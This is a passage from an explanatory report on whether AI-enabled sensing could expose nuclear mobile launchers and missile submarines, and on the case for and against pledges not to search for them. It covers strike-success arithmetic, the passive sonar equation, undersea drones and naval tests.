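Green and Long see a contradiction in the claim that exposed launchers would make China use nuclear weapons earlier. They argue that if China is too afraid of American retaliation to use these weapons, exposing its launchers should not change that, and if exposure does frighten China, it should help to deter it. Glaser and Fetter reply that retaliation would probably deter China but might not do so in every case. China might already be fighting for something it could not bear to lose, and exposed launchers would then leave it less time to look for a way out.

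The two sides are partly describing different stages of a conflict. Fear that a war could turn nuclear may discourage China from starting one. Once a small clash has grown into a war that neither government intended, the same fear can no longer prevent the war and makes it harder to stop. An ally that welcomes the capability as a deterrent would also face that danger, and Japan would be much closer to the fighting than the United States.

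### When the rival's arsenal is small

The argument for refusing restraint is stronger in the case of North Korea, which has perhaps 60 warheads and only some missiles that can reach the United States. Glaser and Fetter accept that damage limitation can be worth pursuing when the enemy has few weapons.

Being able to find North Korea's launchers would also make missile defence more useful, because an attack on them would leave fewer warheads to intercept. If such an attack left North Korea with ten warheads to fire, and American interceptors stopped nine in ten, roughly the official goal when Glaser and Fetter wrote, one would get through on average. Lieber and Press have modelled how well satellites could watch North Korea's roads, and Press thinks improved defences could "mop up" the few weapons that survived an attack.

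The ability to find North Korea's mobile launchers would protect the United States better than its allies. North Korea can reach Seoul with many shorter-range weapons, including conventional artillery, so a strike on the launchers that saved Los Angeles could still lead to the destruction of much of Seoul. South Korea has its own plans to strike North Korean missiles for this reason, but its leaders might judge the odds differently from leaders in Washington.

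Leaders could trust such a capability too much, because nobody can test all of it. Militaries can practise parts of the search. According to Press, the American approach has been to study a rival's habits in peacetime, place sensors where its forces are likely to pass and practise following them. But North Korea may behave differently in a war and put launchers in places it has never used before. Nobody can rehearse destroying all the launchers at once either.

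A small error in the estimate could have terrible results. If planners tell a president that they have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, they should expect two or three to survive. If the true figure is 85 per cent, the expected number is seven or eight, and the president would learn the true figure only after giving the order. The errors may also be linked, because a decoy that fools the software in one valley will probably fool it in the next.

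*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study by Paul Bracken, gives another reason for caution. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so would be dangerous in any crisis. North Korea might disperse its missiles merely to show resolve. An American or South Korean government that could see them leave their bases might conclude that the North was preparing to attack, and strike first itself.

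### Giving a rival a reason to bargain

Refusing the pledge might also give the United States something to trade. If American sensors threaten China's launchers, China has a reason to negotiate, and Washington could offer to limit its search in return for a cap on missiles. Washington would have less to offer if it had already promised not to search.

The search could also make a rival protect its forces with money it might otherwise spend on attacking. American strategists call this imposing costs, and often cite the Cold War hunt for Soviet submarines as an example. Green and Long describe how hard it is to hide a mobile missile for long. Crews need fuel and rest, and must coordinate with support vehicles. If they use radio, an enemy may intercept it, and if they rely on military telephone lines, they can patrol only where the lines run. Steep mountain roads offer cover but slow the launchers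 down. Green and Long use these details to argue that a search might succeed, but the details also show why hiding is expensive.

But a rival can choose a cheaper response, and Bracken thinks the most likely one is to deploy more nuclear missiles. That would burden the United States too, by giving it more targets to find and more warheads to intercept. Glaser and Fetter add that China is wealthier and more technically advanced than the Soviet Union was, so it can sustain the competition for longer. The Arms Control Association argues that damage-limitation requirements have enlarged American and Russian arsenals for decades, and that dropping those requirements would make talks easier.

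The bargaining argument also conflicts with the arguments about saving lives and reassuring allies. A government that thinks the search could save millions of Americans will be reluctant to trade it away, and an ally that relies on it may object if Washington does. To gain anything from bargaining, the United States would have to be willing to accept the pledge on the right terms. The bargaining argument therefore supports delaying the pledge and asking for something in return, rather than refusing it altogether.

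### Keeping up in military AI

Militaries also have a reason to develop this ability that has little to do with nuclear strategy. Bracken finds that the United States, China and Russia are sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile targets. They want to destroy missiles that could harm them, but they also do not want to fall behind in military AI. Finding a moving launcher requires combining satellites, drones, cyber-espionage, data analysis and fast weapons, and a military that learns to do this can use the same skills elsewhere.

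Supporters of the search can fairly say that a broad pledge would deprive armies of valuable practice. But armies could develop many of the same skills by tracking ships, air defences or conventional artillery. Neither China nor Russia needs to practise on nuclear missiles to learn data fusion. Bracken writes that China mainly tracks ships and aircraft, while Russia concentrates on disrupting NATO's movements in Eastern Europe.

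Bracken describes the fear of falling behind as a cause of the race, not as a justification for it. He finds that no major power has seriously studied how the search could affect nuclear stability in the long term. Much of the race is hidden in algorithms and data centres, so a government that assumes its rivals are ahead may keep investing even when its planners doubt that a disarming strike would ever work.

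### Why the pledge would cost states unequally

A pledge would most disadvantage the states that are best at searching, above all the United States, and most benefit those whose forces are easiest to find. The table applies to a pledge that all these states accept and that covers submarines and nuclear-armed mobile launchers without exceptions.

| State | What it would give up | What the pledge would help to protect |
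|---|---|---|
| United States | The most advanced search capability, on land and at sea | 14 submarines that are already well hidden; no mobile launchers |
| Russia | Searching for American, British and French submarines | 13 submarines and 198 mobile intercontinental missiles |
| China | Less today, but possibly a strong capability later | 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, nuclear-armed DF-26s and six relatively noisy submarines |
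| Britain | Its part in tracking Russian missile submarines | Its entire nuclear force |
| North Korea | Almost nothing | The mobile launchers on which it relies |
| South Korea | The search on which its plan to strike North Korean missiles depends | Nothing of its own |

If Glaser and Fetter are right about China, the United States would lose less than the table suggests. They judged the American capability to be already modest and declining in 2016, when China had far fewer launchers. Green and Long think it could work much better than that, and if they are right, the pledge would require a real sacrifice. The two sides disagree about how much the United States would give up largely because they disagree about how well launchers can be hidden.

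The United States would give up more by extending the pledge to North Korea, because the capability is more likely to succeed there. It could make the pledge only to Russia and China and continue to search for North Korean launchers. That would preserve the most useful part of damage limitation, and South Korea would not have to abandon its own plans. But American satellites and software could still search for launchers across the border in China, and Beijing would have to trust that they were not being used that way.

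Green and Long doubt that Beijing would trust such a promise. The United States would still buy most of the same sensors for other purposes, and they expect China to assume the worst about them. They cite THAAD, an American defence system against shorter-range missiles. It poses no technical threat to China's long-range missiles, they write, but Beijing still treated it as evidence of hostile intentions. If China reacted to a pledge the same way, the United States would accept the disadvantages of restraint while China kept building as though no pledge existed.

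## The case that no pledge is needed

A promise not to search for hidden forces matters less if the search would fail anyway. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, argue that even very capable AI is unlikely to let one major nuclear power disarm another. The attacker would have to find all of its rival's hidden forces at once, without being able to rehearse the attack, while the rival worked hard to keep them hidden. Winter-Levy and Lalwani favour arms control talks and do not argue against a pledge. But if they are right, enough submarines and launchers would survive to retaliate even without a pledge.

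### Finding everything at once

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear forces. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving boat would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. The attacker would also have to destroy launchers, silos and bombers within minutes or hours, before their crews could respond.

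Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 launchers in the field, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of tracking each one at the moment of attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of tracking all 10 submarines is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent. For all 100 launchers it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. On average, five launchers would go untracked.

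| Chance of tracking each target | All 10 submarines | All 100 launchers | Launchers expected to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last two rows are less reassuring for the defender. At 95 per cent the attacker is almost certain to miss at least one launcher, but at 99.9 per cent it would find all of them nine times in ten. The figures also assume that every weapon works. If weapons destroyed only 95 per cent of the submarines the attacker was tracking, its chance of sinking all ten would fall from 60 per cent to about 36 per cent.

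An attacker might wait until it could see every launcher at once. If it loses and regains launchers at random, it will have all 100 in view about 0.6 per cent of the time, or roughly 52 hours a year. But if it loses track of each launcher about once a day, it will lose one of the hundred about every 15 minutes, and a land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. To know that it had them all in view, the attacker would also need to know exactly how many launchers its rival had and that none of those it was tracking was a decoy.

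*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build AI that matches people at most kinds of work, includes a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike succeeds completely, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The gain must then be at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is zero, the gain must be at least two-thirds of D when the chance of success is 60 per cent, and about 166 times D when the chance is 0.6 per cent. No gain could be that large if D is the loss of most of a country's cities.

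But the formula treats every failure as equally bad. Missiles from five surviving launchers could kill millions of people, but missiles from all 100 could kill many more. A government that wanted only to limit damage would consider finding 95 of them a success, so this arithmetic doesn't refute Kroenig's case for keeping the capability.

The attacker couldn't be sure of its real success rate either. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that a full rehearsal would involve thousands of steps and might provoke the rival to fire first. Lalwani added on the podcast that to be completely certain, the attacker would need to have seen through every countermeasure, including any the rival was saving for a war.

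Meanwhile, the defender can lower the percentage cheaply. Besides using nets and decoys on land and jamming at sea, a government could order its launchers to transmit less, or use its own AI to feed false information into channels that American intelligence monitors. It could also make the launchers drive faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area in which it could be after a given time. Many of these steps need no advanced technology, so a state behind in AI could still take them. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019), a War on the Rocks commentary, goes further and argues that AI could help hiders as much as finders, or more.

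Leaders might also hold back from an attack they expected to succeed. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but chose not to use them against it. Winter-Levy says this was partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. That is a single case, and a defender would be unwise to rely on it.

### When one cause affects every target

In practice the chances are not independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and broken codes against many targets. This can make a disarming strike much more or much less likely than the simple calculation suggests.

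An attacker is more likely to find every launcher if it can hack its rival's systems. Winter-Levy mentions that AI might help a state hack the systems its rival uses to track and communicate with its own submarines, and a similar intrusion on land could expose every launcher. Suppose the intrusion has a 95 per cent chance of revealing all 100 launchers and otherwise reveals none. The attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of finding any given launcher, and an average of five still escape, but its chance of finding all of them rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, it faces the whole force. By the formula above, the prize would have to be worth only about a nineteenth of the damage, and a desperate leader might take those odds.

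A shortage of drones has the opposite effect. If the attacker has only enough drones to follow 95 of the 100 launchers, it may again have a 95 per cent chance of watching any particular launcher, but it can never watch all 100 at once.

If the classifier (software that sorts images into categories) were fooled, the 95 per cent estimate could be wrong for every target at once. If the rival fitted its launchers with new covers that changed their outline, and the true figure dropped to 60 per cent, 40 of 100 launchers would escape instead of five.

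A state can ensure that no single secret would expose its whole force, for example by using separate codes for separate units. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think nuclear arsenals might resist advanced AI partly because they are old-fashioned. American weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although a hacker might reach the systems that transmit launch orders.

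Disrupting those orders could delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to search. But some states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

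### If research moves faster than the defenders

All of this assumes that the defender has time to react, and AI might shorten that time. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Sensors would then make a century of progress between 2030 and 2040, reaching a level otherwise expected around 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

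Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects ballistic-missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. In the OpenAI scenario, AI also speeds up only the search for submarines. If it sped up progress in quieting just as much, new boats might be no easier to find than before. Older boats would become easier to find, since a navy can update their software and tactics but can't easily rebuild their hulls.

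Pimpale (2026) worries more about cost than discovery. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they are too expensive. It uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the disadvantage would shift to the state with the missiles.

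Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors together. If a lagging state responded by building more silos, each silo might cost more to build than the leader would spend to defeat it. Submarine-launched missiles flying on low paths could also cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, fast enough to exploit a 15-minute period in which every launcher was in view.

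The article's own figures support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of that spending, about a third to a half of the total would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require a steep fall in production costs. Pimpale gives a reason to think this could happen. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

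Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fast progress could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy says a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI if a threatened government was slow to respond. Winter-Levy thinks the window could be larger if the advance came from better analysis of existing data, which rivals might not notice, than if it required thousands of new sensors in the ocean.

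Even then, Winter-Levy expects the laws of physics, the need for testing and the caution of leaders to slow an attacker. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk. But bureaucracy slows defenders too, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to systems critical for strategic defence generally take a very long time, so a defender might be unable to keep up if science accelerated.

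So far, the evidence that AI speeds up research is strongest where people or computers can easily check the answer. AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Pimpale also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Neither example shows that a navy can field a new sensor sooner. Unlike a proof, which is finished once someone has checked it, a submarine detector has to work at sea against crews trying to defeat it. Then a factory has to build it in large numbers and a navy has to deploy it.

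In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that there were "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science. Their most concrete example for submarines concerns superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance and can be used in very sensitive magnetic detectors. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be more practical at sea. AI was showing promise in the search for them, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

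Even familiar technology is slow to field. The United States is already working on a constellation of radar satellites, and Pimpale expects the first to launch in 2028. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

Software that analyses existing data avoids many of these delays. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already has more satellite and intercept data relevant to mobile launchers than its analysts can process. A sudden improvement in finding launchers is therefore easier to imagine than one in finding submarines, which would probably also require many new sensors.

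### Arming against a danger that may not exist

Even if hidden forces are safe, their owners might not believe it. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in which researchers warn that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of the researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

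That figure doesn't show that the United States could find the launchers, and a president who doubted the software might take much longer than 90 seconds. But a Chinese government that believed the figure might still give itself less time to decide.

Published fears don't reliably predict what a government will build. Kristensen and colleagues cite a Pentagon report that China's warhead stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had slowed. According to Stanciuc, forecasters still widely expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The slowdown may also have come before the latest worries about AI.

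The measures that keep hidden forces safe can also be dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that launchers have more accidents if they drive faster. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme possibilities. More states might build systems like Perimeter, or a weak state might hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, relying on the damage to the world's climate to deter an attacker. This threat would not require a missile or a submarine. So even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that deterrence will survive, the world could still be more dangerous than it would be if states had less to fear from searches for their hidden forces.

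### Cheap insurance or an empty gesture

If hidden forces will stay secure anyway, a state that promised not to search for them would give up little chance of disarming a major rival, but it would still lose some ability to limit damage. The promise would therefore be a small sacrifice only for a government that already considered trying to limit damage from a large arsenal futile or too dangerous.

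How much protection a pledge would offer depends on its wording. A pledge not to target hidden forces would offer almost none, because a state could easily reverse it. A pledge not to build software that combines data to find those forces would offer more, because a state that broke it would first have to develop and test the software, which would give its rivals some time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance.

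A state that had just gained a large lead would be the most tempted to break the pledge, and that is also when the pledge would matter most. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty if only the lagging side stood to gain. The leader would also benefit if its rival felt less pressure to fire early, but it might not care about that if it expected to be able to disarm the rival. States would have a better chance of agreeing before any of them had such a lead.

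A pledge could even do harm if a government trusted it and spent less on decoys, quieter submarines or secure codes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect hidden forces to survive because governments will keep working to protect them, and they would have to keep doing so under a pledge.

Governments could also reduce some of the fear without promising anything about the search for submarines and launchers. Lalwani suggests checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping lines of communication open and being careful about calling AI a "wonder weapon". A government that toned down such talk would lose no military capability, and its rivals could observe the change directly.

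## What AI adds to the search for submarines

How much a pledge would protect submarines depends on how much farther away AI would let a navy hear them. Seawater blocks most other ways of finding a submarine from a distance. Radar waves die out almost at the surface because seawater conducts electricity, and light fades within a few hundred metres even in clear water. Low-frequency sound, however, can travel hundreds of kilometres.

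Navies can search for submarines with active or passive sonar. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the target can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. Passive sonar only listens for sounds the target makes, such as the hum of pumps and gears or the beat of a propeller. Because it doesn't reveal the searcher, a submarine hunting in an enemy's waters has little choice but to rely on it.

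### The passive sonar equation

Engineers use this equation to work out whether a passive sonar will detect a submarine:

**SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT**

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels means ten times the power and 3 decibels about twice. SE is the signal excess, the margin by which the submarine's sound exceeds what the sonar needs. When SE is zero, the sonar typically detects the submarine about half the time.

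| Term | What it measures | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How loud the submarine is, one metre away | Its design, its maintenance and its speed |
| TL, transmission loss | How much sound fades on the way to the sonar | Distance, water conditions and the seabed |
| NL, noise level | Background noise at the sonar | Shipping, weather and deliberate jamming |
| AG, array gain | How much noise a group of microphones can reject by listening in one direction | Longer arrays and better processing |
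| DT, detection threshold | How far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise to keep false alarms rare | Longer listening and better processing |

AI can help with the last two terms by separating a faint signal from noise, but it cannot make the submarine louder or stop the sound from fading.

Suppose a submarine's source level is 120 decibels, the noise level is 60, the array gain is 20 and the detection threshold is zero. These numbers are invented, and 120 decibels is quiet underwater, where decibels use a different reference than in air. The sound can lose 120 − 60 + 20 − 0 = 80 decibels on the way to the array and still be detectable. In deep water, sound spreads in all directions and loses 20 log₁₀ r decibels over r metres. It loses 80 decibels over 10,000 metres, so the detection range is 10 kilometres.

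If AI improves the processing by 3 decibels, the sound can lose 83 decibels instead of 80 and still be detected. The range grows by a factor of 10^(3/20), or about 1.4, from 10 to 14 kilometres. In shallow water, the surface and the seabed trap the sound, so it spreads roughly like a widening cylinder and loses only 10 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance. The same improvement then multiplies the range by 10^(3/10), or about 2. The area a fixed sensor covers grows with the square of the range, so it doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second.

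Real gains in detection range would differ because the water and the seabed absorb some of the sound, which makes each extra kilometre harder to gain. But in some deep waters sound refocuses at intervals, so a small improvement could let sensors detect submarines in a distant ring of ocean.

### How far the gain goes in a patrol area

Stefanick (2025) estimates in *Undersea nuclear forces* that Russia's missile submarines patrol about 3 million square kilometres of sea, and China's about the same. American ones can use tens of millions. A fixed sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, roughly one ten-thousandth of the Russian or Chinese area. If its coverage quadrupled, it would still cover less than one two-thousandth of either area.

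A moving searcher covers more water. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines, each of which patrols its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two attack submarines search each area. He assumes, in the Americans' favour, that they know the boundaries of each area, that every boat detects anything within 10 kilometres while moving at 10 kilometres an hour, and that there are no false alarms or defenders. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. But a moving target can slip into water already searched, so the Americans need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any given missile submarine.

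The table adds a 3-decibel gain to Stefanick's search. A moving searcher sweeps a strip whose width grows in proportion to its detection range, so the search rate rises by a factor of 1.4 or 2, which is less than the increase in the area a fixed sensor covers.

| | No gain | 3 decibels, spherical spreading | 3 decibels, cylindrical spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 10 km | 14 km | 20 km |
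| Time for a 95% chance of finding a given submarine | 180 days | 130 days | 90 days |
| Chance of finding all five within 60 days | 10% | 23% | 45% |

The gain would make ten attack submarines as useful as 14 or 20. That matters to a navy that had only 50 in 2022 and would need 20 to search for Russian and Chinese boats at once. The gain would help a government that wanted to limit damage, but one that wanted to disarm its rival would still be more likely than not to miss at least one submarine after two months. Its attack submarines would also have to trail the boats they had found without losing them.

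Searching for American submarines would take about ten times as long, because they have at least ten times as much ocean to hide in. On the same assumptions, it would take about five years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given boat, or two and a half years with the larger gain.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection range. Stefanick chose 10 kilometres after looking at calculations by Chinese researchers for the Miyako Strait, a passage between Japanese islands that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. They estimated that an array towed by an American ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and that a large seabed array would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. These are modelled ranges, and the real ones are secret.

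Local conditions can matter much more than a 3-decibel gain. East of Hainan, an island where China bases missile submarines, researchers measured transmission loss that changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, background noise has lately risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has grown, so three more years at that rate would cancel a 3-decibel gain.

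*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that, over the longer term, warming will change how sound travels under water and so affect how well submarines can hide.

AI might be especially useful for adapting to such changes, but it needs data. Stefanick finds that neural networks can beat older methods at particular sonar tasks when they have enough data, and that the best systems combine them with knowledge of ocean physics. Their performance still falls as the signal gets fainter, and he knows of no comprehensive test of how they cope with changes in noise and sound transmission. Navies can collect recordings most easily in their own waters, where they can leave sensors in place for years and know which of their ships and submarines were passing. He therefore expects AI to help navies protect their missile submarines at least as much as it helps them hunt an enemy's.

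A tracking program has to group contacts that come from the same submarine. If false contacts are too dense, it joins them into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Beyond a certain density, which varies by system, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

### Quantum sensors, satellites and better microphones

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) compares the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. Eli Sanchez, who studied the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

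He gives his reasons in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of the research for an earlier seminar. The summary relies on rough calculations of what each sensor could do and, for AI, on what researchers have demonstrated in unclassified work. A secret advance could therefore prove him wrong about AI, but a secret way around the physics that limits the other methods seems less likely.

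**Quantum sensors.** Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors do not address what limits detection today. For example, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull shrinks with the cube of the distance. Stefanick puts the usual range of magnetic detection at about one kilometre. Some people claim that quantum magnetometers could reach six kilometres, where the signal would be 216 times weaker than at one. Even with that range, the sensor would cover only about a third of the area of a sonar with a range of 10 kilometres, and a more sensitive instrument would also be easier to fool with a magnetic decoy. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* is also sceptical of claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", and adds that most quantum prototypes are too fragile for combat.

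**Satellites.** Sanchez judges that finding submarines from space, with either ordinary sensors or lasers, would require advances far beyond what now seems plausible. Radar can sometimes detect the surface effects of a submarine's wake, and American and Soviet scientists worked hard on this method from the 1970s. But the effects are weaker when a submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines on patrol usually are. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which the chance of detection also fell sharply in high winds.

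Lasers can detect objects beneath the surface, but they need a lot of power and a clear sky. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7,000 metres a second, so its laser must fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times as it passes over. Stefanick cites a model in which each pulse needs about one joule, so the laser would need about two kilowatts. Clouds, which cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would often block it. Any other object 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

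Sanchez puts advanced acoustic sensors in the same category as quantum sensors. A better microphone picks up both the submarine and the background noise more clearly. Longer arrays and longer listening can help separate the two, but Stefanick notes that the sea scrambles sound over distance and time, which limits how much these methods help.

Using AI on passive sonar is the exception because it gets more out of recordings that navies can already make. Those recordings may contain a submarine's sound that is too faint or too jumbled for older software to recognize. Once a program has extracted most of the useful information, however, further gains have to come from better data.

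### Why it is hard to network the ocean

Some forecasts assume many more sensors rather than better ones. If thousands of cheap drones were spread through the sea and shared their acoustic data, a submarine would have to pass close to one of them. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Horowitz (2026) described long-endurance undersea drones as a way for Beijing to maintain persistent surveillance at lower cost.

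In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor dispute the forecasts and conclude that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks of connected devices that find and attack targets. They expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

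Radio hardly works under water, so drones have to communicate mainly by sound. A message takes nearly seven seconds to travel 10 kilometres, can carry very little data, and may reveal the drone. Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much you can communicate" with a distant underwater drone.

One of the best uses of AI is to combine the raw recordings from several sensors before deciding whether a submarine is there, which lets a computer find a fainter target. A drone that can send only a short report can't support this. It has to decide alone, and its report leaves out faint evidence that might have mattered when combined with other recordings. Cables can carry the full recordings, so combining them is much more practical for fixed sensors near a friendly coast.

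Stefanick estimates how many drones it would take to trail an American submarine across the open ocean. Each drone would eventually run low on energy and have to hand over to another, at a place nobody could predict. If drones could signal one another over 10 kilometres, the searcher would need one in every square 10 kilometres across, or 100,000 to cover 10 million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. Building drones that could travel farther would not reduce the number much, because the spacing depends on how far they can communicate. Even a 10-kilometre signalling range is optimistic, since a signal that loud could warn the submarine.

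Drones also have limited endurance. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large American drone with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, lasting about 30 hours, or 2,780 kilometres at half that speed, lasting about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay out for months. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects a quiet nuclear-powered drone to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

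The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the opposite view, arguing that drones capable of tracking American missile submarines are inevitable. It points out that a submarine may struggle to hear a small, slow drone and would reveal its own position if it searched with active sonar. This is a reasonable argument about a single drone close to a submarine, but it does not explain how the drone would find the submarine or keep up with it.

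Drones are more promising in places that submarines have to pass through. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide. If each sensor could hear a slow submarine 5 kilometres away, a line across the strait would need 25 sensors. If AI doubled the range, 13 would do. Building such a line would be a far smaller project than covering an ocean, though the state whose submarines used the strait could try to jam the sensors or cut their cables.

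Few navies have large drones ready for such work. Jones told O'Connor that the United States had no major operational programme for them, and its navy's Orca drone is about five years late. China displayed two very large models, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a parade in September 2025. Jones said outsiders could not tell whether China's drones were operational or "a form of misdirection".

### What navies have tested and what they have announced

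The US Navy tried AI-assisted sonar at sea in July 2026, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating devices that detect underwater sound and transmit it. Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software then helped the crews identify targets. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that when the system picked up a new sound, operators could label it, retrain the model and send an update to the aircraft.

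Lockheed says a crew can monitor eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and estimates retraining takes less than five minutes. The reported results don't include detection range, accuracy or the rate of false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate how many decibels the software might add.

Doubling the buoys from four to eight would still be useful. If each could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, together they could cover about 630 square kilometres instead of 310. Fast retraining would also help crews respond when a rival changed the sound of its submarines or introduced a new decoy. But if an operator mistook a decoy for a submarine, the update could spread that mistake to other aircraft within minutes.

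China has a much bigger plan, known as Transparent Ocean. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe it as five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. They see a Chinese-Russian exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025 as an early demonstration. The two navies linked their communications and shared tracks and data on sea conditions in real time. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave deep-diving submarines with nowhere to hide. The exercise is evidence that the two navies can share information, but not that they can find a quiet submarine.

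Parts of the Chinese effort have moved beyond planning. Stefanick cites a fibre-optic listening array that China completed in 2010 and a 2017 project to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Jones told O'Connor that China was also mapping huge areas of the western Pacific seabed. Such maps have commercial and scientific uses, but they would also help sonar software predict how sound travels.

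Peck also mentions a claim in Chinese media that researchers have developed AI that combines sonobuoy recordings with measurements of water temperature and salinity. The approach makes sense, because temperature and salinity both affect the path of sound.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Sound loss near Hainan varies by 20 to 30 decibels with direction | Measurements at sea |
| American arrays can detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 63 km | Chinese calculations |
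| SensorMAX doubles the number of buoys a crew can monitor | Lockheed's statement after a naval exercise |
| Retraining SensorMAX takes under five minutes | Lockheed's estimate |
| China and Russia can share tracks in real time | Chinese state media's account of an exercise |
| Transparent Ocean will expose submarines across the western Pacific | A stated goal |
| China has very large undersea drones | A parade, which did not show whether they work |

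The most serious forecast against Sanchez comes from an Australian National University study. The team judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and doubted that countermeasures would keep pace. Williams (2020), who co-wrote the study, introduced it to a wider audience in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*

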